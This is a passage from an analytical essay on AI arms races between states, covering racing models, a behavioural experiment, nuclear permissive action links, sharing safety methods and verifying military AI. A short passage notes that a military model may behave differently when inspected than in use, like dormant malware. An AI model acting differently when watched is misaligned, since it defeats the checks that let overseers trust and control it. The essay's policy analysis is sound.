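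*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Low risk lets them race forever, and high risk rules racing out. The game with K behaves in the same way, but governments act on the K they believe in. If both think K is 10 when it is really 30, they will race and each end with a payoff of −60, although both would have chosen assurance had they known the true value.

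Unequal rivals may be more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, the lagging state does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the two states are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. This result may not hold for highly hostile rivals.

### What players did when they fell behind

Governments also watch one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that countries may face a trade-off between AI capability and safety, particularly if they think others are not taking comparable safety measures. Such beliefs would make no difference in a game played only once. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested what people do when they play repeatedly and can see each other's moves.

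Its data come from 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

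A player who won or tied after choosing unsafe development every time had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the group. The chance was proportionally lower for players who had made fewer unsafe choices, and losers did not face this risk.

These rules gave players a strong incentive to take a small risk. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose safe development tie and earn 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins by half a step. Even in the 90 per cent group, that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, so the player's expected earnings rise to about 99. Choosing unsafe development in all nine rounds would reduce them to about 12.

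The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Players were about equally reckless whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions, and the clearest was imitation. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8.

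The effect named in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

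Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much rivalry adds to recklessness. It also left out shared harm, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Still, if people copy unsafe moves, they may also copy safe ones. That gives a state some reason to show its rival that it is being careful, or even to help that rival.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of such help. Their designers must make a weapon that always works when the proper authority orders its use and never goes off otherwise, which specialists call the always/never problem. Each safeguard against accidental or unauthorized detonation could itself fail and stop the weapon from working when its use is ordered.

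Around 1960 the United States had many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them assigned to allied forces. Engineers at Sandia developed a coded lock for them. War on the Rocks explains that a warhead with such a lock will not arm until someone enters the right code. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, President Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons already sent or due to go to NATO commands, "for both non-U S and U S forces". A summary of the supporting papers, reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, shows that the locks were meant to stop a thief or an "individual psychotic", and also to prevent troops from using the weapons too early, in a crisis or in battle.

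Officers disliked the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Officials renamed the device from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link" in the hope of making it more acceptable to the armed forces. The officers' objection was reasonable. If one lock in 100 jams, a force of 1,000 weapons loses ten. But if an attack cuts a unit off from whoever holds the codes, the unit can't use any of its weapons just when it needs them. War on the Rocks argues that no command system can fully combine the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons.

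In this case civilian leaders demanded control, and the armed forces had to be coaxed into accepting it. Generals who want weapons they can direct don't necessarily want their superiors to be able to lock those weapons.

### Telling allies and enemies

The American government wanted other nuclear states to have such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them. France later received secret American help with nuclear safety. But in the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with locks, because helping might have revealed too much about American warheads.

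Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) explains such differences partly by the complexity of the technology. A rival can learn a simple safeguard from a speech, but a complex one depends on know-how that is hard to write down. Specialists from both countries then have to work together for a long time and may give away secrets. In military AI, advice to test drones under jamming is simple enough to share in a speech. Teaching a rival to find hidden faults in a targeting model would be more like helping it design a modern lock for nuclear weapons.

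Horowitz is right that such help could make a rival's weapons more effective, but the two-state game suggests that giving it can still be worthwhile. Suppose one state finds a testing method that raises the value of an assured system from 85 to 91, with b = 60 and K = 10 as before. The increase is just enough to make that state choose assurance, while its rival, without the method, still goes fast.

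| | State with the method | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the method secret | −19 | −1 |
| It shares the method | 0 | 0 |

Sharing the method leads the rival to choose assurance as well, and both states gain. If K were 20, the rival would choose assurance even without the shared method, and the first state would give up an advantage of 6 and gain nothing in return. Sharing therefore benefits the first state when it changes the rival's choice. A government would have to judge in advance whether it will, and could easily be wrong.

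### Proving reliability to a rival

Two states that play the game every year could agree to choose assurance, each threatening to go fast if it catches the other cheating. A state that cheated secretly would gain 5 a year until it was caught, then lose 20 a year once racing resumed. Three years of cheating would gain it 15, less than it would lose in one year of racing. But the honest state would lose 25 a year until it caught the other, so before signing it will want a way to check for cheating.

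The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked much the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that no equivalent test exists for AI. No instrument can examine a model's files and establish that it will obey an order to hold fire.

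Watching the model in a trial is not enough, since it may behave differently elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this problem to malware that stays inactive while analysts examine it. The owner could also install different software as soon as the inspectors left, which is much easier than swapping a missile.

A state that hands over its targeting software to prove that the software is reliable may make it less reliable, because an attacker who can inspect a model can usually find better ways to fool it. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the general objection that inspections expose weaknesses. They also discuss the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system because research is spread across many countries and companies and most of it also has civilian uses. They expect military AI to be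 harder to verify.

Their main technical proposal is to monitor the computing power that goes into military AI, since computers leave physical traces. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but nobody has tested this. The link seems doubtful for small weapons, since the cheap module that guides a Ukrainian drone to its target uses too little computing power to fall under any plausible limit. Monitoring might work better for the large models that help plan campaigns.

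A modest agreement could avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is proving that a system works. To enforce a promise not to rush, a state only needs to know whether its rival tested a system before fielding it. Observers could watch trials on an open range, or the two sides could announce new autonomous weapons some months before deploying them. Fujimoto and Benz favour confidence-building measures of this general kind, which rely on openness and cooperation rather than limits on weapons. But a rival could stage the trials, and much AI testing takes place indoors on computers.

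### When reliable weapons make attack more tempting

Even if both sides could prove that their weapons were reliable, war might not become less likely. A government that would gain 100 from a successful surprise attack and lose 150 from a failed one breaks even when the chance of success is 60 per cent. If its weapons give it a 50 per cent chance, it has good reason not to attack. If more reliable weapons raise the chance to 70 per cent, the attack has an expected gain of 25. The rival can make the same calculation and may put its forces on higher alert, which makes an accidental war more likely.

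Reliable machines can also make people less willing to doubt them. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, distrusted the system and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, because sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered it. Fujimoto and Benz use the case to argue for human control. A more reliable system would have raised fewer false alarms, but an officer who had never seen it make a mistake might have believed this one.

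Better control has the similar side effect of making weapons easier to deploy. Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies because he worried about who could use them. His June 1962 order to install locks covered weapons still "to be dispersed", so the locks made it easier to send more.

Some kinds of safety help an attacker less than others. A more accurate missile improves the odds of a surprise attack, while a reliable way to recall a missile does so only indirectly. Methods that help an attacker less are therefore safer to give to a rival. Even a recall method carries some risk, because a commander who knows he can recall his weapons may be quicker to launch them in a crisis, and the other side will see only that they are on their way.
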